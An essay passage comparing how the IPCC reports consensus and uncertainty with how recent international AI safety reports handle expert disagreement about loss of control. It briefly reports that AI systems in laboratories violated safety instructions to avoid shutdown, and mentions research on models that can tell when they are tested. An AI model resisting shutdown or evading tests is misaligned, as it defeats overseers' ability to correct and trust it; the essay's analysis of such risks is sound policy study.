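In a study published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understands the likelihood words as the IPCC intends. They asked 223 volunteers in the United States to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates were too close to 50%, so the volunteers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable. Their answers also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

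Budescu and colleagues published a larger test in 2014, with more than 10,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Each read eight sentences from the same report. In one, the IPCC called it "very likely" that heatwaves and heavy rain would become more frequent, meaning a probability above 90%. Most volunteers put it at around 70%, and only a small minority gave an answer in the intended range. Volunteers who saw the numerical range printed beside each term gave answers closer to the IPCC's meaning. The pattern was similar across languages.

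The tests show that defining a word is not enough to make readers use the definition, though the volunteers were members of the public and climate officials may read the terms differently. The 2021 summary still gives the ranges in a footnote. Printing them in the sentences that use the terms would add a few characters and probably prevent many misreadings.

### How the IPCC reported disagreement over climate sensitivity

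Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-run warming expected from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Somerville, 2025, *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC*). In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate. Pearce (2013) quotes the footnote that gives the reason: "a lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

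The dispute was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 3.9 extra watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it loses that much more energy to space. If it loses λ more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is 3.9 ÷ λ, which is 3°C if λ is 1.3 and 2°C if λ is 1.95. Several estimates based on measured warming since the nineteenth century implied a sensitivity near 2°C, while climate models averaged just over 3°C.

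The authors were able to report both a finding and their disagreement. They gave a range they could agree on, with at least a 66% probability, and said that they could not agree on a best estimate within it. They also said that the disagreement was between lines of evidence, so researchers knew what they needed to reconcile.

In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate of the long-term warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, half as wide as in 2013. It attributed the narrower range to better knowledge of climate processes, evidence from ancient climates, and the climate's response to increased heating.

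Most importantly, researchers could now explain why measured warming had suggested a low sensitivity. In recent decades the ocean had warmed unevenly, with little warming in the eastern tropical Pacific. This pattern favoured low clouds there, which reflect sunlight, so the planet lost more energy per degree of warming than it would in the long run. The records therefore made λ look too large. After researchers allowed for this, the records were compatible with 3°C. Studies of clouds also gave stronger evidence that clouds amplify warming overall, and evidence from ancient climates helped rule out very low and very high values of sensitivity.

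The 2013 range was the same one the IPCC had used in the 1990s, which a 1998 study described as an anchor for the policy debate. An agreed range can last for decades because the evidence keeps supporting it or because each group of authors hesitates to depart from it, and readers cannot tell which from the range alone.

### What an AI report could copy

Bengio's team could adopt several of these practices in its next edition without better evidence about AI. It could publish reviewers' comments with its answers, and appoint review editors to check that each section reflects the real controversies. Writers could record their own estimates before discussing them. The team could also define a likelihood scale and print the numbers beside the words, so readers would not have to guess what "modest-likelihood" means.

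Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice on conditional findings would be particularly useful. If one finding depends on another, they suggest that authors assess how sure they are of each separately. Bengio and the other contributors to the 2025 edition already tied loss of control to the pace of progress. They could also give one likelihood for extremely rapid progress and another for loss of control if progress is that rapid. Experts who disagree about the first might agree about the second.

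Line-by-line approval would be much harder to copy because AI changes so quickly. The IPCC's two main reviews take at least 14 weeks in total. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as in the study that the UN panel cites, it would grow by about 40% to 75% during the reviews alone. Governments might manage to approve a page or two of findings, but they would also gain the power to delay those findings.

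The IPCC's numerical findings often depend on resources that AI researchers do not have. Climate scientists run the same experiments on many models and compare the results. They also have temperature measurements going back to 1850 and evidence of much older climates from ice and sediment. The physics they study does not change between reports, so a measurement from 2013 was still useful in 2021. AI researchers have only a few years of data on systems that companies keep replacing, and no past case of loss of control from which to estimate how often it happens. They could survey experts for probabilities, which IPCC guidance permits, but the figures would rest largely on judgement.

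The philosopher Boaz Miller, whose work De Pryck and Hulme discuss, proposes that a consensus is a sign of knowledge under three conditions: the experts share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the people who agree come from varied backgrounds. Governments can help meet the third condition by nominating people from varied backgrounds. The other two are harder to meet for loss of control, since the 2024 contributors wrote that experts had no agreed method for assessing its likelihood.

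When the processes behind an outcome are poorly known, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to rate the evidence and agreement, and to explain the factors that govern the outcome. IPCC authors who followed this guidance would probably not state a level of confidence about loss of control. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues explained the factors when they traced the disagreement about loss of control to capabilities, propensities and deployment. They could also rate the evidence and agreement without claiming to know more than they do.

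The AI reports could also keep the question the same from one edition to the next. The IPCC's 2013 and 2021 estimates are comparable because both are for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The AI reports have changed both their definition of loss of control and the period they consider. If the next edition and a later one kept the same definition and period, comparing them could show whether new evidence had brought experts closer together.

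## The case for reporting the range of views

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio said that describing experts' disagreements in detail would help governments make informed policy and encourage the research needed to "help clear the fog". He named the IPCC as the project's inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), so he was not rejecting its example.

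The contributors also hoped that the work would move them "closer towards consensus". Experts would set out where they differed, researchers would study those points, and later editions would have more agreement to report. This works best for disputes that evidence can settle soon, such as whether a model can copy itself onto another computer, which experts can test. Experts who disagree about how well governments will regulate AI in the 2030s mostly have to wait for the evidence.

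Bengio gave another reason in February 2026, at a session on science and AI governance. He said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret existing research (transcript in Digital Watch, *Why science matters in global AI governance*, 2026). He wanted assessors to tell policymakers where scientists agree, where the evidence is strong and where there are only clues. If an outcome could be catastrophic, he thought policymakers should pay attention to the clues without waiting for proof. He compared the problem to climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. There is too little past evidence to be sure that any particular one will occur.

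Philosophers and climate researchers had made similar arguments years earlier, mostly as criticisms of the IPCC.

### Forced agreement misstates the evidence

In "Should We Aim for Consensus?" (2010), the philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore argued against requiring scientific panels to be unanimous. They start from the fact that competent experts often disagree after examining the same evidence. If a panel's authority depends on unanimity, dissenting members will feel pressure to give way or keep quiet. The panel will then report more agreement than there is, and its readers will misjudge the state of the evidence.

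Careful researchers can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) supports this with a 2018 experiment by the psychologist Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, who gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had made different but defensible choices about how to analyse the data. This result counts against an objection that supporters of consensus might raise, that the same evidence should lead all disciplined minds to the same conclusion and so lasting disagreement suggests that somebody has reasoned badly.

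In *Consensus*, Beatty (2018) later applied the argument to the IPCC, writing that its no-objection rule leaves much unsaid about how far the group's members agree.

While drafting part of a report for the US National Research Council, Robert Socolow, a Princeton engineer who advises policymakers, wanted to tell readers the chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range in 2007. He took "likely" to mean 66% and split the remainder evenly between the two ends, which gave (100 − 66) ÷ 2 = 17%, about the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. But the IPCC had written only that values above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded" (Socolow, 2011, *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*).

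When Socolow asked why, Martin Manning, one of the leaders of the 2007 physical science report, told him that the experts had split. Some thought a sensitivity above 4.5°C "very unlikely", while others thought nobody could determine a probability at the upper end. Socolow estimated that the less worried experts would have put it at about 5%. Everyone could accept "cannot be excluded" because the phrase is true whether the probability is 5% or 17%, but this also meant that a government could learn almost nothing from it about the size of the risk.

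The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so the chance of a value above the range could have been anywhere from zero to 34%, not specifically Socolow's 17%. It is also unclear whether the worried experts were right, since the IPCC lowered the top of its likely range to 4°C in 2021. But governments would have been better informed in 2007 if they had known what the experts disagreed about. Socolow suggested that future authors write "Some of us think" and then give a probability. Bengio's team does report what some experts think, but it does not give probabilities for loss of control.

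Beatty and Moore wanted panels to keep making joint statements. They thought that members could accept a statement as the group's position after a fair debate, while a minority went on disagreeing in public. Hulme (2013) supports them in *Lessons from the IPCC* by comparing panels to courts and parliaments, which make authoritative decisions by majority. Few people think a ruling invalid because one judge dissented. Hulme also quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who said he would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it.

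The philosopher Haixin Dang wants scientific groups to publish a minority report alongside the majority's whenever they cannot reach consensus. A well-argued dissent can improve the majority's text, as the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found when her colleagues revised their opinions in response to hers. *Minority Reports* (Dang, 2023) also describes a psychology project in which 21 laboratories tested whether people's facial expressions influence their emotions. The project recruited both supporters and critics of the theory, and promised that dissenters could publish their objections with the results. Nobody needed to, because the main text covered the disagreements.

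Experts rarely use the right to dissent. The US National Institutes of Health's consensus panels, which were modelled partly on courts, produced more than 160 reports between 1977 and 2013 but only three minority reports. The panels may usually have agreed, or they may have addressed objections in the text. Experts may also have disliked dissenting publicly, even when the rules invited them to. If so, a right to add a note, such as the one Bengio's panel members had in 2024, does not reveal much of the disagreement. Describing the competing views in the main text, as Bengio's team does, avoids this problem because no individual has to dissent publicly.

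The argument applies only where experts really disagree. If nearly all of them accept a finding, an assessor who presents a range of views without saying how many experts hold each also misstates the evidence.

### Governments need to know what experts dispute

A second argument is that policymakers have to choose between policies, and the best policy often depends on which expert is right. If assessors report only what all the experts accept, policymakers may not find out that they face such a choice.

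For example, Digital Watch reports that Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, said at the February 2026 session that predictions of AI eliminating jobs point towards a universal basic income, while predictions of it changing jobs point towards retraining. Economists on both sides could agree that "AI will have significant effects on employment", but a finance minister could not use that statement to decide which policy to fund.

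In *Beyond consensus*, van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010) describe three ways for scientists to deal with uncertainty when they advise governments. Scientists can quantify it, build a consensus, or be open about what they do not know. Numbers can suggest more certainty than there is. Consensus hides dissent, which van der Sluijs and colleagues consider extremely relevant to policy. Openness can draw so much attention to uncertainty and minority views that people forget what scientists agree on.

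When a report sets out the range of expert views, a government can look for policies that work whichever experts are right. For instance, a rule that AI companies must report serious incidents would be useful whether loss of control is likely or very unlikely, but a ban on training more capable systems would be hard to justify if the experts who find the scenario implausible are right. The government can start with the reporting rule while it gathers evidence on whether a ban is justified.

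Where the disagreement appears also matters. As far as van der Sluijs and colleagues could tell, the IPCC's authors did report diverging views in the chapters of the 2007 assessment, but the summaries for policymakers gave no insight into them, so an official would have had to read the whole assessment to find them. The 2024 AI report was better in this respect, because Bengio and the other contributors put the disagreement about the pace of progress among the highlights of the executive summary.

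Andy Stirling, a science policy specialist who has served on several advisory committees, warns that officials who see only one interpretation can become too confident. He reviewed 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) recommends "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts set out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions behind each.

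Stirling responds to the worry that ministers cannot use such advice by pointing out that the Bank of England already works this way. The members of its Monetary Policy Committee publish their contrasting views on interest rates, with reasons, and the committee still sets a rate. However, the committee decides by majority vote. The contributors to an AI report do not vote on policy, so a minister who receives their range of views still has to judge between them.

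Stirling also says that in 1999 he and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked policy options for genetically modified crops under different assumptions. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in practice, but Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, welcomed them. Stirling is reporting one minister's praise for his own work, so the story shows only that some politicians want to see disagreement.

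In 2003 Stirling served on a government review of the same crops, which described gaps in knowledge and divergent views. He thought that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to be declared wrong. But reporting a range of views evidently did not make the subject less political. The minutes also recorded that someone had covertly tried to damage his career, and the government did not repeat the approach.

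Some critics go further and argue that a consensus can weaken scientists' authority. For two decades, Dutch governments answered questions in parliament about climate uncertainties by citing the IPCC and the precautionary principle. According to van der Sluijs and colleagues, this gave opponents of the policy a reason to attack the science, because the government had made the science responsible for the decision. Errors in the 2007 assessment were front-page news when they became public three years later. Hulme argues that the IPCC would have been harder to attack if it had recognised credible minority views itself.

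That is plausible but hard to test with one country's history. The Netherlands had a lasting political consensus on climate policy for most of the same period, which many governments would count as a success. Nobody knows whether the IPCC would have faced fewer attacks if it had published dissents, or whether opponents would just have quoted them.

### Consensus may leave out the worst outcomes

A third argument, which includes Bengio's remarks about tipping points, concerns extreme outcomes. Experts find it harder to agree about these than about the most probable outcomes, because extremes often depend on processes that nobody understands well. A panel that publishes only what its members agree on will therefore tend to omit the extremes or describe them vaguely, yet they can account for much of the total risk. If there is a 95% chance of $4 billion in damage and a 5% chance of $100 billion,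 the expected damage is $3.8 billion from the probable outcome and $5 billion from the improbable one, so a government that hears only about the first will prepare for less than half of the expected damage.

The best-known test of this argument is the IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in 2007. Its summary projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) responded that a full exploration of uncertainty had become more important to governments than consensus.

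The range came from computer models that included the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions, and the slow response of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. The models did not include rapid changes in how ice flows into the sea. Scientists had recently watched such a change in Antarctica after a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up in about five weeks in early 2002. The shelf was already floating, so its collapse barely raised sea level, but it had been holding back glaciers on land, which then moved into the ocean faster.

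According to extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and his co-authors criticised the IPCC's 2007 summary for not mentioning the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The previous summary had estimated the ice sheet's possible contribution. They also objected that the new range for sea-level rise was narrower than the old one and had a lower upper end. Readers would have concluded that scientists had become more certain, when recent observations had shown that the ice-sheet models were inadequate. They said the IPCC's authors could have asked experts for estimates instead of relying on the models.

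In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Oppenheimer said that the summary's writers "just chose to avoid the problem". He thought this was typical of consensus, which leaves out the disputed parts even though the biggest changes may come from them. The climate scientist James Hansen suggested in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that scientists' own reticence was also inhibiting them from communicating the threat of a large rise.

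Oppenheimer and his colleagues saw the same pattern in early assessments of the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss from reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all the models left them out. In 1985 scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the neglected reactions turned out to explain it. Some researchers had worried about these reactions beforehand, but according to Grist's extracts, assessments "generally downplayed" this uncertainty until the hole appeared.

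Two later studies looked for causes. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved in the IPCC's work on West Antarctica and studied its documents. They found that new research had undermined the earlier projections, and that the way the IPCC selected authors and organised their work made it harder for them to agree on new ones. The following year, Keynyn Brysse and the same three researchers proposed that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They found more cases of scientists predicting too little change than too much, and suggested that scientists' professional values, such as restraint and scepticism, make them wary of alarming conclusions.

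These studies do not all support the same remedy. If the IPCC's need for agreement caused the omission, reporting a range of views would help. If individual scientists are too restrained, most views in the range will also be too cautious, and governments will still get mostly underestimates. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because Oppenheimer was an author of all of them.

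Measurements offer some support for the critics. Satellites showed the sea rising by 3.2 mm a year from 1993 to 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2 mm for the same period, according to research summarised by Skeptical Science. But consensus was not necessarily to blame, since an author working alone with models that left out rapid ice flow could have made the same mistake.

### The reply from defenders of the IPCC

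*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a letter published in *Science* in January 2008, accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of making "several misleading statements". It objected in particular to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

The IPCC disclosed the omission in its 2007 summary, in a table stating that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. In the text, it added that the upper figures would be 10 to 20 cm higher if the ice loss seen in recent years grew in line with temperature, and that scientists could not exclude larger values. Anyone who read that paragraph knew that 59 cm was not a maximum. Critics answered that a number is easier to remember than its caveats, and that policymakers and scientists would both treat the published range as their starting point. The IPCC was honest, but it gave readers a precise figure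 for the part of sea level rise it could model and only a few sentences about the part that might matter more.

Defenders can also point to the IPCC's record on temperature. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global warming with later measurements. The projections were published between 1970 and 2007 and included those from the IPCC's first four reports. After the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the measurements. So agreed projections are not always too low, though the critics' case is stronger for processes that scientists understand poorly.

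The IPCC later changed how it reported extremes while keeping its agreed findings. In the 2021 summary, Allan and colleagues gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. They stated separately, with low confidence, that they could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. On the graph, they showed this possibility as a dashed line well above the likely range. An engineer designing a sea wall could use the agreed range for an ordinary stretch of coast and the higher figure for a nuclear power station.

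Researchers who work with the IPCC mostly seem to favour this kind of repair. At a 2023 workshop at the University of East Anglia, IPCC authors and other academics agreed that consensus can lead to conservatism, citing the 2007 sea-level projections. They suggested marking disputed statements with an asterisk, publishing minority reports, or giving the number of countries that disagreed. But *UEA Workshop on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Tebboth and Warren, 2023) reports that participants still considered the consensus model necessary because it gives governments a stake in the findings. They also attributed missing caveats partly to word limits on summaries.

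### How far the ice-sheet case applies to loss of control

Critics who called the 2007 report too cautious could check it against an agreed method for calculating sea-level rise. Scientists added the contributions from warmer water, glaciers and ice sheets, and disagreed about the size of one of them. They also knew roughly how much ice there was, so they could put an upper limit on the error in the total.

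Experts on loss of control have no agreed calculation of this kind. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that in research on catastrophic AI risks, "both the structure of scenarios and the values of key parameters are contested". Engineers who assess a nuclear reactor can list most of the ways it might fail and estimate the probability of each. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, so experts disagree about which failures to list and how probable each one is.

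Experts therefore have no agreed central estimate of the likelihood of loss of control that could be too cautious. Nor can anyone be confident that a forced consensus would err on the side of caution. A panel might agree on a reassuring sentence if most of its members considered the scenario implausible, or on an alarming one if most had spent years studying it. Ciarán Seoighe, after all, already found the tone of the 2024 report too negative.

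The tendency to omit disputed subjects does carry over. Contributors who had to agree on every sentence about loss of control could probably all accept that current systems lack the capabilities to cause it, and they might stop there. That sentence would be true, but it would leave out future systems, which experts disagree about and governments most need to prepare for. The 2007 sea-level range was likewise accurate only for the processes it covered. By describing the disagreement, Bengio's team at least keeps governments aware that loss of control is possible.

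An AI assessor who includes every view held by some credentialed expert could give a severe outcome more prominence than the evidence warrants. The IPCC, by contrast, had physical reasons to mention a 2-metre rise, including satellite observations of ice that was already speeding up. In reply to a similar worry, Dang argues that groups whose members respond to reasons are unlikely to publish fringe views. But that depends on the members sharing some standard for what counts as a good reason, and it is doubtful that experts on loss of control do. As a partial safeguard, assessors could print the evidence for each view beside it, so that readers can see which claims rest on experiments and which on argument alone.

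Bengio's team could also follow the layout of the 2021 sea-level projections. It could state what experts agree on about current systems, then separately describe loss of control as an outcome they cannot rule out and say what would make it more likely. But the IPCC could give a height for its extreme case, so an engineer can build for 2 metres without knowing the exact probability. A government told only that experts cannot rule out loss of control would be no better informed than Socolow was in 2010.

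## The case for stating agreed findings

If assessors give a government a range of views without deciding between them, someone else has to decide, perhaps a minister, a lobbyist or a newspaper editor. Most of these people know much less about AI than the assessors do. Supporters of agreed findings want the experts to weigh the views, even if the assessment then takes longer and covers fewer questions.

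### What governments gain from an agreed finding

Governments negotiating limits on AI agents will disagree about costs, trade and inspections. If they also disagree about whether agents can evade monitoring, a government that dislikes the limits for commercial reasons can present its reluctance as scientific doubt. It loses that excuse once its own experts have accepted the same finding as the other governments' experts.

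The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI harms. "Necessary" is too strong, because in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had established what was causing the hole over Antarctica.

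In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a brief for the United Nations University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) make the more modest claim that consensus gives policymakers a stable foundation. They warn that without one, attempts to make AI benefit the public may be "torn down and rebuilt". Their example is genetically modified crops, which caused intense public controversy in the 1990s and 2000s. After decades of studies, the World Health Organization and national academies endorsed the finding that approved crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones. Since then, people have often argued instead about ethics and economics, which are matters for governments and voters.

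Andy Stirling, by contrast, praised a British review of the same crops for describing divergent views. Both lessons can be right, because whether a crop is safe to eat is a different question from whether a country should grow it.

Governments can also find it hard to reject findings they have agreed to. Under the IPCC's line-by-line approval, a government that disputes a finding has to explain why its own delegates accepted it. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani cites research that attributes a "perceived binding force" to the IPCC's summaries, because governments are not supposed to reopen them in UN climate talks.

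Governments sometimes reject findings that experts have agreed on. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture that criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. Velasco and colleagues attribute this to differing economic interests and entrenched policy positions, which firmer agreement among the experts would not have removed.

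An agreed finding also makes selective quotation harder. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report describes some experts as considering loss of control "implausible" and others as considering it "likely to occur", so an official can accurately quote whichever view they prefer and leave out the other. If the contributors had agreed on a single finding, an official who disliked it would have had to argue against it.

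Finally, an agreed finding is useful because it can be shown to be wrong. Critics could show what the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range left out because the report gave figures, but nobody will be able to show that a range of views from "implausible" to "likely" was mistaken.

### The objection that AI experts are too divided

Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Bommasani, who contributed to the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, considers it the best synthesis available but argues that nobody has an established process for forming consensus on AI policy. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, could develop one. It could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and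 after the conference. Bengio's team could then report the results.

Bommasani would start with narrow questions. EU law requires developers to test the riskiest general-purpose models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether rules should apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An executive order by President Biden set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Some defend such thresholds, some consider computation a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures. Regulators need answers to both questions, and the answers depend heavily on technical knowledge.

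The obvious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much to state agreed findings. Bommasani notes that some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. One of Bommasani's replies is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. This is true but incomplete, because the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021 largely because researchers had worked out why estimates based on measured warming were too low. Without that discovery, more years of discussion would probably have changed the range little.

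Bommasani is more persuasive in arguing that experts can agree about things other than the size of a risk. Researchers who disagree about whether to prioritise present or future harms may all want better ways to measure AI systems. They can also agree on how to answer a question before they agree on the answer. The 2025 contributors, for example, reported a consensus that people should judge openly released models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. Experts still disagree about the size of that added risk, but they are trying to estimate the same quantity.

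Experts may have to agree on methods before they can agree on how likely a risk is. Velasco and colleagues draw on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who described an early stage in which researchers share no ground rules and many theories compete. Research on loss of control seems to be at this stage, since experts have no agreed method for assessing its likelihood. A panel cannot fix that by holding more meetings about the likelihood, but it might make progress by agreeing on which tests to trust and what to measure, as Bommasani proposes.

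Bommasani acknowledges that focusing on consensus can exclude or downplay extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about these.

### Manufactured doubt

Supporters of agreed findings also have a historical reason to be wary of publishing disagreement. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how American tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence that smoking causes cancer without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. The companies funded research into other causes of disease, promoted scientists who had reservations, and pressed journalists to report both sides. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway traced similar campaigns about acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming, some involving the same few scientists. The campaigns helped to delay regulation by making the science look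 less settled than it was.

Oreskes also worked on the studies that criticised the IPCC's caution about ice sheets, so she has documented both experts who understate a danger and campaigners who exaggerate the disagreement about it.

The main reply is that the tobacco companies misrepresented the state of the research, whereas Bengio's contributors are trying to describe it accurately. Independent researchers had largely accepted the link between smoking and cancer while the companies were still calling it an open question. AI researchers with no commercial stake disagree about loss of control, and an assessor who concealed this would also misrepresent the research. A reader can tell the two situations apart by checking whether experts who aren't paid by an interested company still disagree, and how many experts are on each side.

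The reply is sound, but lobbyists can still quote doubt from an official report instead of manufacturing it. For example, a company that opposes a testing requirement can accurately quote the statement that some experts consider loss of control implausible. Assessors can make such quotation less misleading by stating how common each view is, printing any relevant agreed finding beside each view, and disclosing who employs the experts. Disclosure matters particularly in AI because private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and these companies decide how much outsiders can learn about their models.

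Industries can exploit consensus too. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS relies heavily on AI companies for funding and that many people from industry attend, and proposes managing conflicts of interest much as the conference already does when it reviews papers. That may be enough for a question about test quality. But on a question that could cost the companies billions, they would gain more from a reassuring consensus, issued by a conference they help fund, than from any number of doubts they could quote.

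### Agreement on research priorities in Singapore

Singapore brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the revised agreement, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. All contributed as individuals, so their employers have not endorsed the text. Bengio sat on the steering committee, and Stephen Casper was one of the lead writers.

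The contributors agreed on fairly specific research goals. On loss of control, they want safety tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. In 2026 they made "societal resilience" (preparing society for failures and misuse) a separate area of research, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. Experts can evidently change an agreed text within about a year when the evidence changes.

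They could agree on all this without agreeing on how large the risks are. Suppose a research programme would cut the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one hundredth of its current value. An expert who puts that probability at 1% expects the programme to save 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. One who puts it at 50% expects it to save $50 billion. If the programme costs $100 million, both will support it. If a regulation has the same effect but costs $10 billion, only the more worried expert will support it.

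The Singapore Consensus is a good guide to cheap measures that most experts would support whatever they think of the risk. A government considering an expensive measure cannot infer from it that most experts would support that too. The contributors excluded AI policy research, which probably made agreement easier.

The agreement also required little compromise, because the contributors named priorities in seven policy areas, from child safety to cyberattacks, without ranking the areas. A researcher who considers loss of control implausible could accept its inclusion as long as the harms they study were included too. A funder with a fixed budget still has to decide which areas matter most, and that decision depends partly on the disputed probabilities.

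### What the UN panel agreed

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attempted a harder task, because its mandate covers the risks themselves. Its 40 members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. In July 2026 they jointly stated that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". They also agreed that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

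The statement about methods of control is the most useful of these. It is about the present, and a developer with a reliable method could refute it by demonstrating the method. The statement about catastrophic outcomes is much less informative, because "may" could mean a probability of 1% or 90%. It resembles the phrase "cannot be excluded" in the IPCC's 2007 report, which frustrated Robert Socolow. Bengio used similar wording in the United Nations press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Most experts could accept that sentence, including those who think such harm very unlikely.

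The members wrote that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as systems gain more agency, and that current oversight mechanisms cannot adequately manage it. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report described divided opinion, but it used a stricter definition of loss of control. The panel did not define the term. Losing control of one agent could include an incident that an engineer ends within hours, so a sceptic about the severe scenarios could sign the panel's statement without changing their view.

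The members also described the direction of AI progress more confidently than some experts would. They wrote that the field is advancing towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems", and their list of possible trajectories does not include one in which progress stalls. At the launch, however, Bengio gave journalists a wider range of views than governments would find in that part of the text. He said some researchers thought AI had reached a plateau. He knew of no evidence for this but said companies could "hit a wall" the next month, according to a United Nations transcript. He added that others thought the exponential trend had a good chance of continuing, and many feared an acceleration.

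The panel did report disagreement on some subjects. It wrote that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections while others contest this. It was more precise about the economy, where conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cited a survey in which the vast majority of the disagreement remained when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress. The experts were therefore disagreeing mainly about how labour markets would respond, which is useful for a finance ministry to know.

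Elsewhere the members presented open questions as gaps in the evidence. They listed seven areas as examples of where they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI might help private groups to cause a pandemic. Loss of control is not among the seven, although its likelihood is one of the most disputed questions in Bengio's report. A list of gaps does not show governments where informed people have reached opposite conclusions.

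Readers disagreed about whether the approach had worked. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the panel for moving AI governance "from a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence" and for its candid list of gaps. Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticised the panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate also required it to document disagreements. The criticism is fair on loss of control and the pace of progress, but less so on the economy.

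### How the 40 members settled the text

Governments reached consensus on creating the panel partly by leaving out what they disagreed about. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, but the resolution did not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes this to governments adopting a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles.

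Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, said at the launch that the members, appointed in February, wrote the text in about a month and a half. She said that a group of 40 scientists does not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

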